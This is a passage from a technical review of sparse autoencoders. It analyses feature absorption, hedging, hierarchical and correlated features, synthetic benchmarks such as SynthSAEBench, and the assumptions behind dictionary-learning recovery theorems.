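Hedging limits Matryoshka SAEs because their inner groups are in effect narrow SAEs. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the two errors can cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, the SAE was nearly perfect when the inner group's loss had a weight of 0.25. When the children fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's samples, no single weight worked well for all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

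### Children that share a direction

Zhang and colleagues use the word absorption for a different failure, in which a family of children collapses into one latent for their shared direction. In their analysis, this happens when the penalty for each active latent, λ, exceeds λ_c = α²k/(k − 1), where k is the number of active children and α is the length of the part unique to each child's column, relative to the part they share. This threshold falls from 2α² for two active children to 1.25α² for five. For example, with α² = 0.25, λ = 0.4 and two active children, the total loss is 0.8 with separate latents and 0.9 with the parent alone, so the children stay separate. With five, the losses are 2.0 and 1.65, so they collapse.

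Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary on 30 combinations of family size and α², with 20,000 samples for each. The λ at which using the parent gave the lower loss on half of the samples was within 6% of the prediction for every combination. Close agreement was to be expected, because this test trained no SAEs and only computed the two losses that the formula compares. The only real approximation was to use the most common number of active children for all samples. In a better test, with trained SAEs, the SAEs switched within one step of the predicted number of active latents in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with 16 children, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's unique parts.

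The children in this model fire independently, so co-occurrence cannot cause their collapse. They violate the incoherence assumption, because any two child columns have a cosine of 1/(1 + α²), which is 0.8 at α² = 0.25. The parent has no firing pattern of its own, since its coefficient is the number of active children. The result therefore concerns overlapping directions more than hierarchical supports, and it doesn't predict when a parent's latent will fail to fire on "short".

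### SynthSAEBench

Most toy models have only a handful of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted a test closer to the scale of a language model, so SynthSAEBench places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per sample. Firing rates range from 40% down to 0.05%, with many more rare features than common ones. The feature directions are random and nearly perpendicular, and a feature's largest cosine similarity with any other averages about 0.15.

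The features depend on each other in two ways. First, 10,880 of them form 128 trees, in which every parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child never fires without its parent, siblings never fire together, and a child's value rises and falls with its parent's. No feature fires on more than 40% of samples, so every parent-child pair has a lift of at least 2.5. For a parent that fires at the average rate of 0.2%, the lift would be about 480.

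The other source is soft correlation among all the features, produced by thresholding correlated Gaussian numbers (a Gaussian copula). Each sample's numbers are mixtures of 25 shared random factors plus independent noise. At the standard setting, the correlation between two of these numbers is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. For two features with average rates, this gives a lift of about 1.6 or 0.6, a far weaker dependence than within the trees.

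Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million samples each, with five random seeds at every sparsity level. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as the true features. They measured recovery by the mean cosine between decoder columns and true directions after the best one-to-one matching, and by the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its closest feature.

Matryoshka SAEs were best on both recovery measures, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both. Two popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, performed almost identically. Allowing more active latents reduced missed detections but increased false alarms. Logistic regressions trained on the true labels reached a mean F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear readout can therefore detect these features well, and most of the error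 comes from how SAEs learn.

Some of the published variations change the dependence between features:

| What varied | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of soft correlation | 0 to 0.25 (standard 0.1) | F1 fell slightly as correlation rose |
| Number of shared factors | 1 to 100 | Almost none |
| Shape of the trees | Two children per parent, six levels | Same ranking of SAE types at the extremes |
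| Dimensions | 256 to 1,536 | Larger effect than soft correlation |

Removing the soft correlation raised F1 only slightly, so soft correlation explains little of the gap to the logistic regressions. But the test covers a narrower range of correlations than it appears to, because the generator shrinks all of them if any feature's shared factors would account for more than 99% of its variance. With 25 factors, the shrinking begins at a strength of roughly 0.125, so the runs at 0.25 have typical correlations of only about 0.08, or a lift of about 2 for average features.

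Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hierarchy and interference between overlapping directions matter more than soft correlation, but the experiments don't separate the effects of hierarchy and interference because none of the variations removes the trees. Comparing features inside and outside the trees wouldn't separate them either. The benchmark assigns the most frequent features to the trees first, so an SAE with 4,096 latents that favours frequent features would rarely learn features outside them.

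There are four features for every latent, so some hedging is almost unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width to imitate language-model SAEs, but it means that the scores mix the effects of a shortage of latents with those of hierarchy, correlation and interference.

Reconstruction can be a misleading measure in such a mixture. As the number of dimensions fell and the feature directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but their recovery scores got worse, because they were fitting the overlaps between features.

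### Failure without dependence

Two other studies include tests with fully independent features, and most of the SAEs still fail. Korznikov and colleagues ran a simpler version of their test with widely varying firing rates, in which all 3,200 features fire at the same rate of 0.6%. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct average of 20 active per sample. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active for every sample, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types recovered almost none. One of these, BatchTopK, which fixes only the average over a batch, found 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about two thirds of the variance.

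TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the true features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features leaves training less room to reach other solutions. When firing rates varied, TopK's recovery fell to 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

That last result matters for any test of hierarchy, because a strict child can never be more common than its parent and is usually rarer. The firing rates in this test were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.0003% to 6.3%. If an SAE recovers the most frequent 8% of the features, its cut-off is a firing rate of about 3%. With that cut-off, it would recover the parent in the running example, which fires at 5%, and miss the children, which fire at 0.5%, even if all six features fired independently.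 Recovering the parent but not the children is therefore not enough to show that nesting was the reason.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) uses 256 features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs, and varies the share of pairs that are nested. An ordinary feature fires on 1 sample in 32, but the child in a nested pair fires on only 1 in 1,024, so the experiment confounds the effect of nesting with that of making the child 32 times rarer.

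Lionel Levine had posed the experiment as an open problem, to find out when SAEs stop recovering the features and start merging nested pairs into one latent. In Plascencia's 200 training runs, no SAE matched all 256 features with a cosine of at least 0.95, and no latent met the definition of a merged pair. The typical feature had a cosine of 0.47 to 0.73 with its closest latent, even though reconstruction was almost perfect. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. Doubling the training time did not change it. Neither did a more common training method, tested in 3,300 further runs covering every combination of nesting, penalty and width. With 512 latents, the best settings matched 4.6% of the features without nesting and 4.5% when every pair was nested.

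However, these SAEs were much less sparse than those for language models. Each sample had about eight true features without nesting, and fewer with it. In the 200 main runs, the average number of active latents ranged from about 75 to 123, depending on the setting. This is more than the 64 dimensions of the activations, although the count includes latents that were barely active. With so many latents per sample, an SAE can reconstruct almost anything without finding the true directions. The study is good evidence that accurate reconstruction does not imply recovery of the true features, but weak evidence about SAEs with 59 active latents in 2,304 dimensions.

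### How much of the failure is due to dependence?

A rough measure of interference helps to compare the tests. If k features are active in n dimensions, each with a value of 1 and a random direction, the projection onto any one feature's direction contains noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/n), compared with a signal of 1 if that feature is active.

| Test | Features and dimensions | Active per sample | Interference | Best result |
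|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia, without nesting | 256 in 64 | 8 | 0.35 | 4.6% of features |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal rates | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 99.9% of features |
| Korznikov and colleagues, varying rates | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 43% of features |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 in 768 | 34 | 0.21 | F1 of 0.88 |
| Gemma Scope SAE with 59 active latents | Unknown in 2,304 | 59, if latents are a fair guide | 0.16 | Unknown |

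Both tests with independent features have more than twice the interference of the Gemma Scope SAE. They show that SAEs can fail when features are independent, but not that SAEs would fail as badly on a language model with independent features. By contrast, the feature directions in the four-feature model are perpendicular and so don't interfere, which leaves dependence as the only possible cause of failure.

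Strict hierarchy causes absorption even when an SAE has exactly enough latents, almost no noise and plenty of data. Better training would not help, since absorption lowers the loss. Soft correlation, by contrast, did no damage in the small tests once the SAE had a latent for every feature, and removing the correlation from SynthSAEBench made little difference. It seems to do harm mainly when the SAE has too few latents.

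For large dictionaries, it is still unknown how much of the failure is due to hierarchy. Measuring this would require two runs with the same directions, firing rates and values, one with the trees and one without. SynthSAEBench could support such a comparison because it already adjusts the sampling so that each feature keeps roughly its intended rate after the tree rules apply. The comparison would be most informative with both 4,096 and 16,384 latents, to separate absorption from hedging.

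### Known concepts in generated text

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used real language models instead of artificial activations, and controlled the text. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 training sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They made a pair of labels, such as positive sentiment and science, increasingly correlated in the data used to train SAEs and probes on Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. They scored the results by the correlation between each concept's label and the latent that matched it best, averaged over concepts.

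Probes, which learn from the labels, were clearly better than SAEs at every correlation. Both the probes and SpADE, an SAE that makes weaker assumptions about the shape of concepts, were fairly stable up to a correlation of 0.5. Above that, most methods got worse, including the probes. A contrastive SAE remained stable until the two labels always occurred together. Since even the probes got worse, part of the problem is in the data, where few sentences contain only one of the two concepts when the correlation is high.

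A threshold of 0.5 is little reassurance about the parent and child in the running example, even though their phi is only 0.31, because the two situations are very different. Labels such as "positive" and "science" are common. If they occurred in a third and a quarter of the sentences, a correlation of 0.5 would mean a lift of 2.2, and each would still often appear without the other. The parent and child have a lift of 20, the child never appears without the parent, and their phi is low only because the child is so much rarer.

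The SAEs also spread concepts over many latents even without added correlation. Most latents responded to a single concept, but a classifier kept improving much until it had at least ten latents per concept. When Mueller and colleagues steered the model by changing individual latents, they usually affected several concepts at once, even when the training labels had been independent. Changing a latent that responds to only one concept can therefore still affect others.

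### Correlated features and incoherence

In SynthSAEBench, two features that often fire together have directions no closer than any other pair, but a trained network may arrange them differently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this with a small autoencoder in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia, and the network has to reconstruct that record from far fewer dimensions. The words are the known features, and their correlations come from real text.

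The network rebuilds word i from

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ_(j≠i) ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ + bᵢ

followed by a ReLU, where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and wᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference from other words. If words occurred independently, it would be noise, and the network would do best to keep the directions nearly perpendicular. But "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so a positive inner product between their directions helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

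With 200 dimensions, words of similar meaning formed distinct clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but became distinct again when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Storing every word separately requires squared weights that total about 10,000, one for each word, whereas a solution that relies on the main correlations needs only about one per dimension. Language models usually train with weight decay, so Prieto and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism explains the clusters and circles found in them. The months of the year, for example, formed a circle in the small network, as they do in language models.

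Such arrangements conflict with incoherence, which requires that no two columns have a large inner product. In a simpler test with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the network placed them around a circle when it had few dimensions. If 12 directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.87. With six or more dimensions, the network instead used pairs of opposite directions, and with 12 it kept all the features perpendicular. The effect of correlation on the directions therefore depends on how many dimensions the network has.

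This is a problem for the clustering algorithms even apart from shared supports, because they treat two samples as sharing a feature if their inner product exceeds 1/2. If the directions for "June" and "July" had a cosine of 0.87 and both features had values of 1, a sample with only "June" and another with only "July" would pass this test despite having no feature in common. The sum-of-squares method avoids this problem because it does not need incoherent columns, but it still limits how often features may fire together.

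## Recovery guarantees that accept structured supports

The guarantees for clustering and moment methods limit how often two features may fire together, and a parent and its strict child usually exceed that limit. Later results relax the limit but require, for example, a small number of random samples or a good initial estimate of the dictionary. Others guarantee recovery of only part of the dictionary.

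### A few random supports among many arbitrary ones

In the semirandom model of Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, only a small share β of the samples needs near-random supports. In that share, each feature fires at about the average rate, k/m. The rate may rise when other features are active, but never above τk/m for some constant τ. An adversary who knows these supports then chooses any supports with at most k active features for the other samples. The nonzero values must again have independent random signs and bounded sizes. The algorithm receives the samples in random order, with no indication of which supports are random.

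The algorithm generates a large number of candidate directions and tests each one. To generate a candidate, it picks an odd number of samples, at least 15, and uses them to compute a weighted average of all the data:

v = average of ⟨a, u₁⟩⟨a, u₂⟩ … ⟨a, u₁₅⟩ a

Suppose the values are ±1, and the 15 samples all contain feature i with the same sign but have nothing else in common. Apart from a shared sign, each inner product is close to xᵢ, so v is close to the average of xᵢ¹⁵a. Feature i contributes xᵢ¹⁶Aᵢ, which averages to P(i)Aᵢ. Any other feature j contributes xᵢ¹⁵xⱼAⱼ, which averages to zero because the signs are independent. So v points along Aᵢ even if j is active in 99% of the samples that contain i.

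But the choice of the 15 samples matters, because if one of them also contained j, v would tilt about 45° towards Aⱼ. The near-random samples are useful because those that contain i rarely contain j. The algorithm can't identify which samples are near-random, so it has to try every set of 15. The running time is polynomial, but the method is impractical because a pool of 10,000 samples has about 10⁴⁸ such sets.

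The proof also has to bound the noise from the other features. With random supports, it could use the fact that P(i and j) is close to P(i)P(j). For arbitrary supports, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan use only the limit of k active features, which implies that the sum of P(i and j) over all j is at most k·P(i).

The histogram test described earlier then removes the wrong candidates by requiring |⟨z, a⟩| to be either close to 0 or at least 1 on nearly every sample. When a candidate z passes, the algorithm replaces it with the average of all samples for which ⟨z, a⟩ is at least 1/2, scaled to unit length. The features that accompany i have random signs, so they cancel in this average, and the estimate becomes much more accurate.

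Candidates are reliable only for features that fire nearly as often as the most frequent one. To find the rest, the algorithm solves a linear program that reweights the samples so that an undiscovered feature is among the most frequent, then starts again.

The result is a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers every column to any desired accuracy. The number of samples grows polynomially in 1/β, but β doesn't affect the accuracy or the permitted k. The largest permitted k is about √n divided by logarithmic factors and by terms that grow with the dictionary's overcompleteness. One of the logarithmic factors, log³²(nm), is about 10⁴⁰ for n = 2,304 and m = 16,384, so the theorem gives no useful limit at the size of a real SAE. If all the supports are near-random, a variant allows k up to about n^(2/3).

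### What happens to a strict child

The near-random share can't contain a strict hierarchy. In a strict hierarchy a child never fires without its parent, but a child in the near-random share would have to do so in most of its samples. P(parent | child) = 1 requires τ to be at least m/k. The theorem's limit on k is inversely proportional to τ, so even τ = m/k would require m to be smaller than √n, which is impossible for an overcomplete dictionary.

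The running example shows this failure, where a parent fires on 5% of tokens and each of its five children on 0.5%. Suppose the values are ±1, the columns are perpendicular and other features are negligible. Any 15 samples that contain the child also contain the parent. If the two features have the same relative sign in all 15, v points almost exactly along A_c + A_p or A_c − A_p. The test rejects both directions because |⟨z, a⟩| = 0.71 on tokens with the parent but not the child.

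If the relative sign varies among the 15 samples, at least one inner product in the weight is ±(x_c + x_p) and another is ±(x_c − x_p). One of these is always zero when both features are active, so only tokens without the child contribute, and v points along A_p. No choice of samples from this family produces the child's column, even though that column would pass the test, since |⟨A_c, a⟩| is always 0 or 1. Reweighting doesn't help either, because the parent is at least as frequent as the child in any selection of tokens.

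A few random exceptions to the hierarchy would be enough for the data to fit the model. Suppose a fraction β = 1% of a million tokens have near-random supports with an average firing rate of 0.36%, while the hierarchy is strict on the rest. The child fires on about 36 of the random tokens, nearly always without its parent, and on 4,950 of the others. The parent is still active on 99.3% of the child's tokens, and the pair's lift is still 20. The child has a given sign on about 18 of the 36 random tokens, just over the 15 that a candidate requires. If β were 0.1%, it would take ten million tokens to get as many.

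The supports in the near-random share have to look random for all features at once, so it isn't enough for each child to have a few exceptions of its own. For spelling, β is zero, because the token "short" always starts with S. For "golden retriever" and "dog", some exceptions are plausible, but nobody has shown that a language model's activations contain such a share.

Exclusive siblings cause no such problem, because the model sets only an upper limit on co-occurrence. The assumption of random signs is a greater obstacle for SAE-like codes. If every active feature had the value 1, the average that refines a candidate for feature i would include a term P(j given i)Aⱼ for every other feature j. In the 99% case above, the refined vector would lie close to Aᵢ + Aⱼ.

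### Unequal firing rates

In the semirandom model's near-random supports, all features fire at similar rates. Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, let the rates differ widely but allow almost no other structure. Their model switches each feature on independently with its own probability, which can be at most 1/6, and keeps only the draws with exactly k active features. This selection makes the features slightly dependent, but every pair's lift stays close to 1. The signs are again random.

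Alternating minimisation starts from a guessed dictionary and improves it in rounds. In each round, it chooses each sample's support by taking the k columns that have the largest inner products with the sample, and fits the coefficients by least squares. It then adjusts the columns to reduce the reconstruction error. Ruetz and Schnass prove that two widely used versions, the method of optimal directions and online dictionary learning, shrink the distance to the true dictionary by at least a quarter per round until they reach the target accuracy.

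The initial guess has to be good. One sufficient condition is that every guessed column lies within a distance of order 1/log m of its true column. For m = 16,384, 1/log m is about 0.1, but with the largest constants that the theorem permits, the distance is only about 0.0006. The guess can also be much further away, even almost perpendicular to the truth, if each guessed column can be matched to a different true column. Its inner product with that column must exceed its inner products with all the others by a factor of order log m. Ruetz and Schnass consider a random guess unlikely to meet even this condition. A clustering algorithm could supply the guess instead, but then its limits on co-occurrence would apply.

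The number of fresh samples the proof requires per round also grows with the inverse cube of the lowest firing rate. If the rarest feature fires once in 100,000 samples, that factor is 10¹⁵. Ruetz and Schnass expect that a better proof could reduce the exponent from 3 to 3/2, which would lower the factor to about 30 million.

The proof treats the matrix of joint firing rates as nearly diagonal, meaning that P(i and j) is small compared with P(i) and P(j). A strict child's joint rate with its parent equals its own firing rate, so the approximation fails. Both algorithms would fail too. Suppose the guess has the correct parent column but has A_c + tA_p in place of the child's column, with a small t. As shown earlier, these two columns reconstruct the child's tokens perfectly. Both algorithms change the dictionary only in response to reconstruction errors, so they leave t unchanged. Random signs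 would in principle reveal the true column, but these algorithms don't use that information.

The model also excludes mutually exclusive siblings, because it gives every pair a positive chance of firing together. Such siblings are probably harmless, since a joint rate of zero only makes the matrix closer to diagonal. Ruetz and Schnass leave realistic pairwise rates to future work, giving the example of natural images, where neighbouring wavelets tend to appear together.

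### A recovery theorem for sparse autoencoders

Chen and colleagues prove recovery for a simplified SAE. Unlike the two previous results, theirs assumes non-negative coefficients, as in real SAEs. But it also requires the strict limit on co-occurrence mentioned earlier, with every conditional rate P(j given i) far below 1/√m.

In the running example, P(parent given child) is 128 times the limit of 0.0078 for m = 16,384, and P(child given parent) = 0.1 is 13 times the limit. If the parent and child were independent, P(parent given child) would be 0.05, still about six times the limit. Two features that fire at the average rate of 0.36% meet the limit only if their lift is below about 2.2. The number of active features is constant in the theorem, so the permitted lift grows as √m. Exclusive siblings meet the limit because their conditional rate is zero.

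A rough estimate explains the threshold. A latent that responds to feature i moves towards the average of the activations that contain i. If feature values are non-negative and similar in size, that average includes every other column Aⱼ in proportion to P(j given i). If all these probabilities equalled r, the m nearly perpendicular columns would add up to a vector of length about r√m, which is small compared with Aᵢ only if r is far below 1/√m. For a strict child with the same value as its parent, the average contains A_c and A_p in equal parts, so the child's latent moves towards the fully absorbed direction.

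In the theorem, each latent starts from a random direction and has a fixed negative bias that keeps it inactive on most inputs. The latents learn independently of one another. With enough latents, each feature has at least one that starts close enough to reach the feature's direction within a constant number of steps. The theorem also requires all the features to fire at similar rates, up to a logarithmic factor, and to have large enough values on a reasonable share of their inputs.

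The guarantee requires a very large number of latents. If s of the m features are active per input with equal values, and each latent fires on a share p of inputs, the bound is roughly m(1/p)ˢ. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used 256 features in 48 dimensions, with s = 3 and p = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 256 million latents. They used only 2,048. Fewer latents are needed in practice because, once one has learned a feature, the others stop moving towards it.

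That experiment also tested the limit on co-occurrence. The share of recovered features fell sharply as the largest conditional rate approached 1/√256, or 0.0625. With three of 256 features active, that rate corresponds to a lift of about 5, well below the lift of 20 in the running example. The agreement with the theory is good evidence that the threshold matters for this training method, at least at this size.

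### Agreement between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if two runs with unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and activations, up to order and sign. This definition doesn't involve true features, so researchers can check it on real models.

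Nelson and colleagues show that, for some dictionaries, even a stable dictionary allows a second encoder to reconstruct the data just as accurately with different latents active. They obtain near-identifiability by adding a condition on the dictionary's geometry. For almost any two inputs, the columns active on either input must approximately preserve the length of any coefficient vector, as perpendicular columns would. This condition applies only to sets of columns that occur in the data, whereas classical theory requires it for every set of a given size, which is infeasible to check. Their modified SAEs had lower reconstruction error and were more stable than standard TopK SAEs.

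The result also restricts supports, in two ways:

- For every latent i, there must be a positive chance that two random inputs share i and nothing else.
- For every two latents i and j, there must be a positive chance that one input contains i, another contains j, and the two share no latents.

If latents fired exactly like the true features, a strict child would violate the first condition, because any two tokens containing the child also share the parent. Clustering failed on the same requirement, since no pair of samples identifies a child. Siblings with a strict parent would violate the second condition, because a token with one sibling and a token with the other both contain the parent. Exclusive features without a shared parent would satisfy the second condition.

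But the conditions apply to the latents of the trained SAE, and absorption can remove the violation. If the parent's latent doesn't fire whenever a child is present, two tokens with the same child can share only the child's latent. The geometric condition limits this, because full absorption with equal values gives the parent and child columns a cosine of 0.71. But a child that fires much more strongly than its parent, like the latent for "short", can absorb it completely with a cosine of only about 0.2. A moderately loose version of the geometric condition would accept that, so two runs could agree on the same wrong dictionary.

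### Subspaces instead of directions

If dependence makes the features in a group impossible to separate, one option is to recover only the subspace they span. Independent subspace analysis, an extension of independent component analysis, takes this approach by allowing dependence within groups but not between them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) applies a similar idea to SAEs by replacing single latents with blocks of several decoder columns. The encoder keeps the few blocks with the largest activations, and a penalty on each block's singular values discourages unnecessary dimensions.

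They first show why an ordinary SAE splits a multidimensional feature. Suppose the feature occupies d perpendicular directions and the SAE has one latent for each. The penalty on summed activations shrinks each active latent by λ, so when all of them are active, the remaining error has length λ√d. An additional latent pointing diagonally between the directions can reduce the loss, so the true directions are not a minimum of the objective if the SAE has spare latents. The same effect produced latents such as "red triangle" in the toy experiments with colours and shapes.

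For blocks, Dalili and Mahdavi prove the opposite. If the block is wide enough and the penalty is not too large, every global minimum uses a single block for the feature and recovers its subspace exactly. The directions within the subspace remain undetermined because any rotation of them is equally good. The block finds the subspace from the covariance of the activations, so the number of samples needed grows only with the square of d. For d = 6, 2,304 dimensions, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, their bound is about 5.3 million activations.

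The proof covers one feature at a time, assuming that no other block is active and that the activations are spread evenly over a sphere. When several blocks are active, Dalili and Mahdavi rely on existing results for finding them. Those results allow arbitrary co-occurrence between blocks but require the blocks' subspaces to be nearly perpendicular. With 59 active blocks, the cosine between any two unit vectors from different blocks could not exceed about 0.0085. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the condition would fail at this scale.

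The running example would need a six-dimensional block for the parent and its children. The theorem doesn't apply to this block because the activations don't lie evenly on a sphere. They lie on the parent's line for half of the family's tokens, and in five planes, each containing the parent and one child, for the other half. The covariance would still reveal all six dimensions if one could isolate the family's activations, and a second analysis inside the block could then find the line and the planes. That analysis would still leave t undetermined for each child, because every A_c + tA_p lies in that child's plane.

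Blocks seem to reduce absorption in practice. On the first-letter test, Dalili and Mahdavi report that the mean absorbed fraction fell from 37.2% to 6.6% on GPT-2 Small and from 24.0% to 18.3% on Mistral 7B. The standard SAEs came from other researchers, and the one for Mistral had 285 active latents per token instead of 80, so part of the difference may have other causes. In a better comparison, all SAEs were trained on the same amount of data from layer 7 of GPT-2. Mean absorption was 0.114 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.046 for the version with blocks, which explained slightly less of the variance.

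### Partial recovery without independence

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study what remains identifiable when features can depend on each other and the map from features to data is unknown. Their proofs use the pattern of which features influence which observed variables. For two groups of observed variables, they prove that recovery does not mix the features that influence both groups with those that influence only one, or the features exclusive to one group with those exclusive to the other. Features within each of these three sets can still mix. If the pattern is varied enough to single out every feature, each one can be recovered up to its own rescaling, which may be nonlinear.

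The theorem doesn't require independence, but its other assumptions conflict with a = Ax in several ways:

- Every combination of feature values must have positive probability density. Sparse features are exactly zero most of the time, and a strict hierarchy rules out any combination in which the child is active and its parent is not.
- The map must be sufficiently nonlinear, which means that the influence of the features on each observed variable has to change from input to input. In a linear model, it is always the same.
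- No two sets of feature values may produce the same data. An overcomplete linear dictionary violates this unless sparsity restricts the values.

Even without these conflicts, the theorem would be little help in understanding typical activations. If feature directions are dense, every feature influences nearly every coordinate, so all groups of coordinates have the same set of features and there are no differences between groups that could be used to separate them. Zheng and colleagues experimented on small artificial datasets and images of objects, where a penalty on the number of influences usually helped to separate properties such as shape and colour.

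Anchor words, used in topic models, suggest another way to handle correlation. An anchor word occurs in only one topic, so it identifies that topic even if the topic usually appears with others. Zheng and colleagues describe a general version of this assumption, in which every feature has at least two observed variables that no other feature influences. For a dictionary of m features, the activations would need at least 2m dimensions, so no overcomplete dictionary can satisfy the assumption. One could instead look for anchor tokens, on which only one feature is active, but a strict child has none because it is active only when its parent is.

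### Building in a hierarchy doesn't make it identifiable

Some methods use a known or learned tree to restrict which features may be active together. The tree rule in Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, for example, rules out complete absorption but not partial absorption. If a parent feature and its child both have the value 1, replacing the child's column with A_c + tA_p lowers the parent's coefficient to 1 − t. The parent's latent remains active for every t below 1, so all of these dictionaries obey the rule.

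Tree-structured sparse coding, an older method, uses a penalty to encourage the same pattern. A common version adds up one term for each feature, namely the length of the vector that contains its coefficient and those of all its descendants. For one parent and one child, the penalty is

√(x_p² + x_c²) + |x_c|

A child adds to both terms of the penalty, while a parent adds only to the first, so activating a parent without its child adds less to the penalty than activating a child without its parent. But the true dictionary does not minimise the penalty, even when the tree is correct. If the true columns are perpendicular and of unit length, and a parent and child are both active with value 1, the penalty is 2.41. Adding t times the parent's column to the child's column, then rescaling to unit length, lowers the penalty to a minimum of about 2.30 at t = 0.31, where the child's column is tilted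 about 17° towards its parent's. The penalty for tokens with only the parent active does not change.

An algorithm can use a tree to work out which latents belong together, but the tree may not determine their directions. Proving that the directions can be identified also requires an assumption about the latents' values, such as random signs.

### The results compared

Only two of the results below accept a strict hierarchy at the firing rates of the running example. Ribot and colleagues require a dictionary with no more columns than dimensions, while Peng and colleagues determine when each feature fires but not its direction.

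| Result | Softly correlated features | Strict hierarchy | Exclusive siblings | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora, Ge and Moitra (clustering) | Yes, within a limit on lift | No | Yes | Columns |
| Barak and colleagues; Ma and colleagues (moments) | Yes, if normalised overlap is small | Only if the child is extremely rare compared with its parent | Yes | Columns, approximately |
| Ribot and colleagues (square dictionaries) | Yes, with random signs | Yes, with random signs and distinct cumulants | Yes, with random signs and distinct cumulants | Columns |
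| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan | Yes, if a share β of supports is near-random | No | Yes | Columns |
| Ruetz and Schnass | Almost none | No | Not covered, but probably harmless | Columns, from a good first guess |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, if conditional rates are far below 1/√m | No | Yes | Columns |
| Nelson and colleagues | Yes, if supports vary enough | No, unless absorption hides it | Yes, unless they share a strict parent | The same latents in each run |
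| Dalili and Mahdavi | Not covered by the main proof | Not covered | Not covered | A feature's subspace, up to rotation |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes, if every combination of values is possible | No | No | Sets of features, for nonlinear maps |
| Peng and colleagues | Within each family | Yes, for parents with two children | Yes | Firing patterns |
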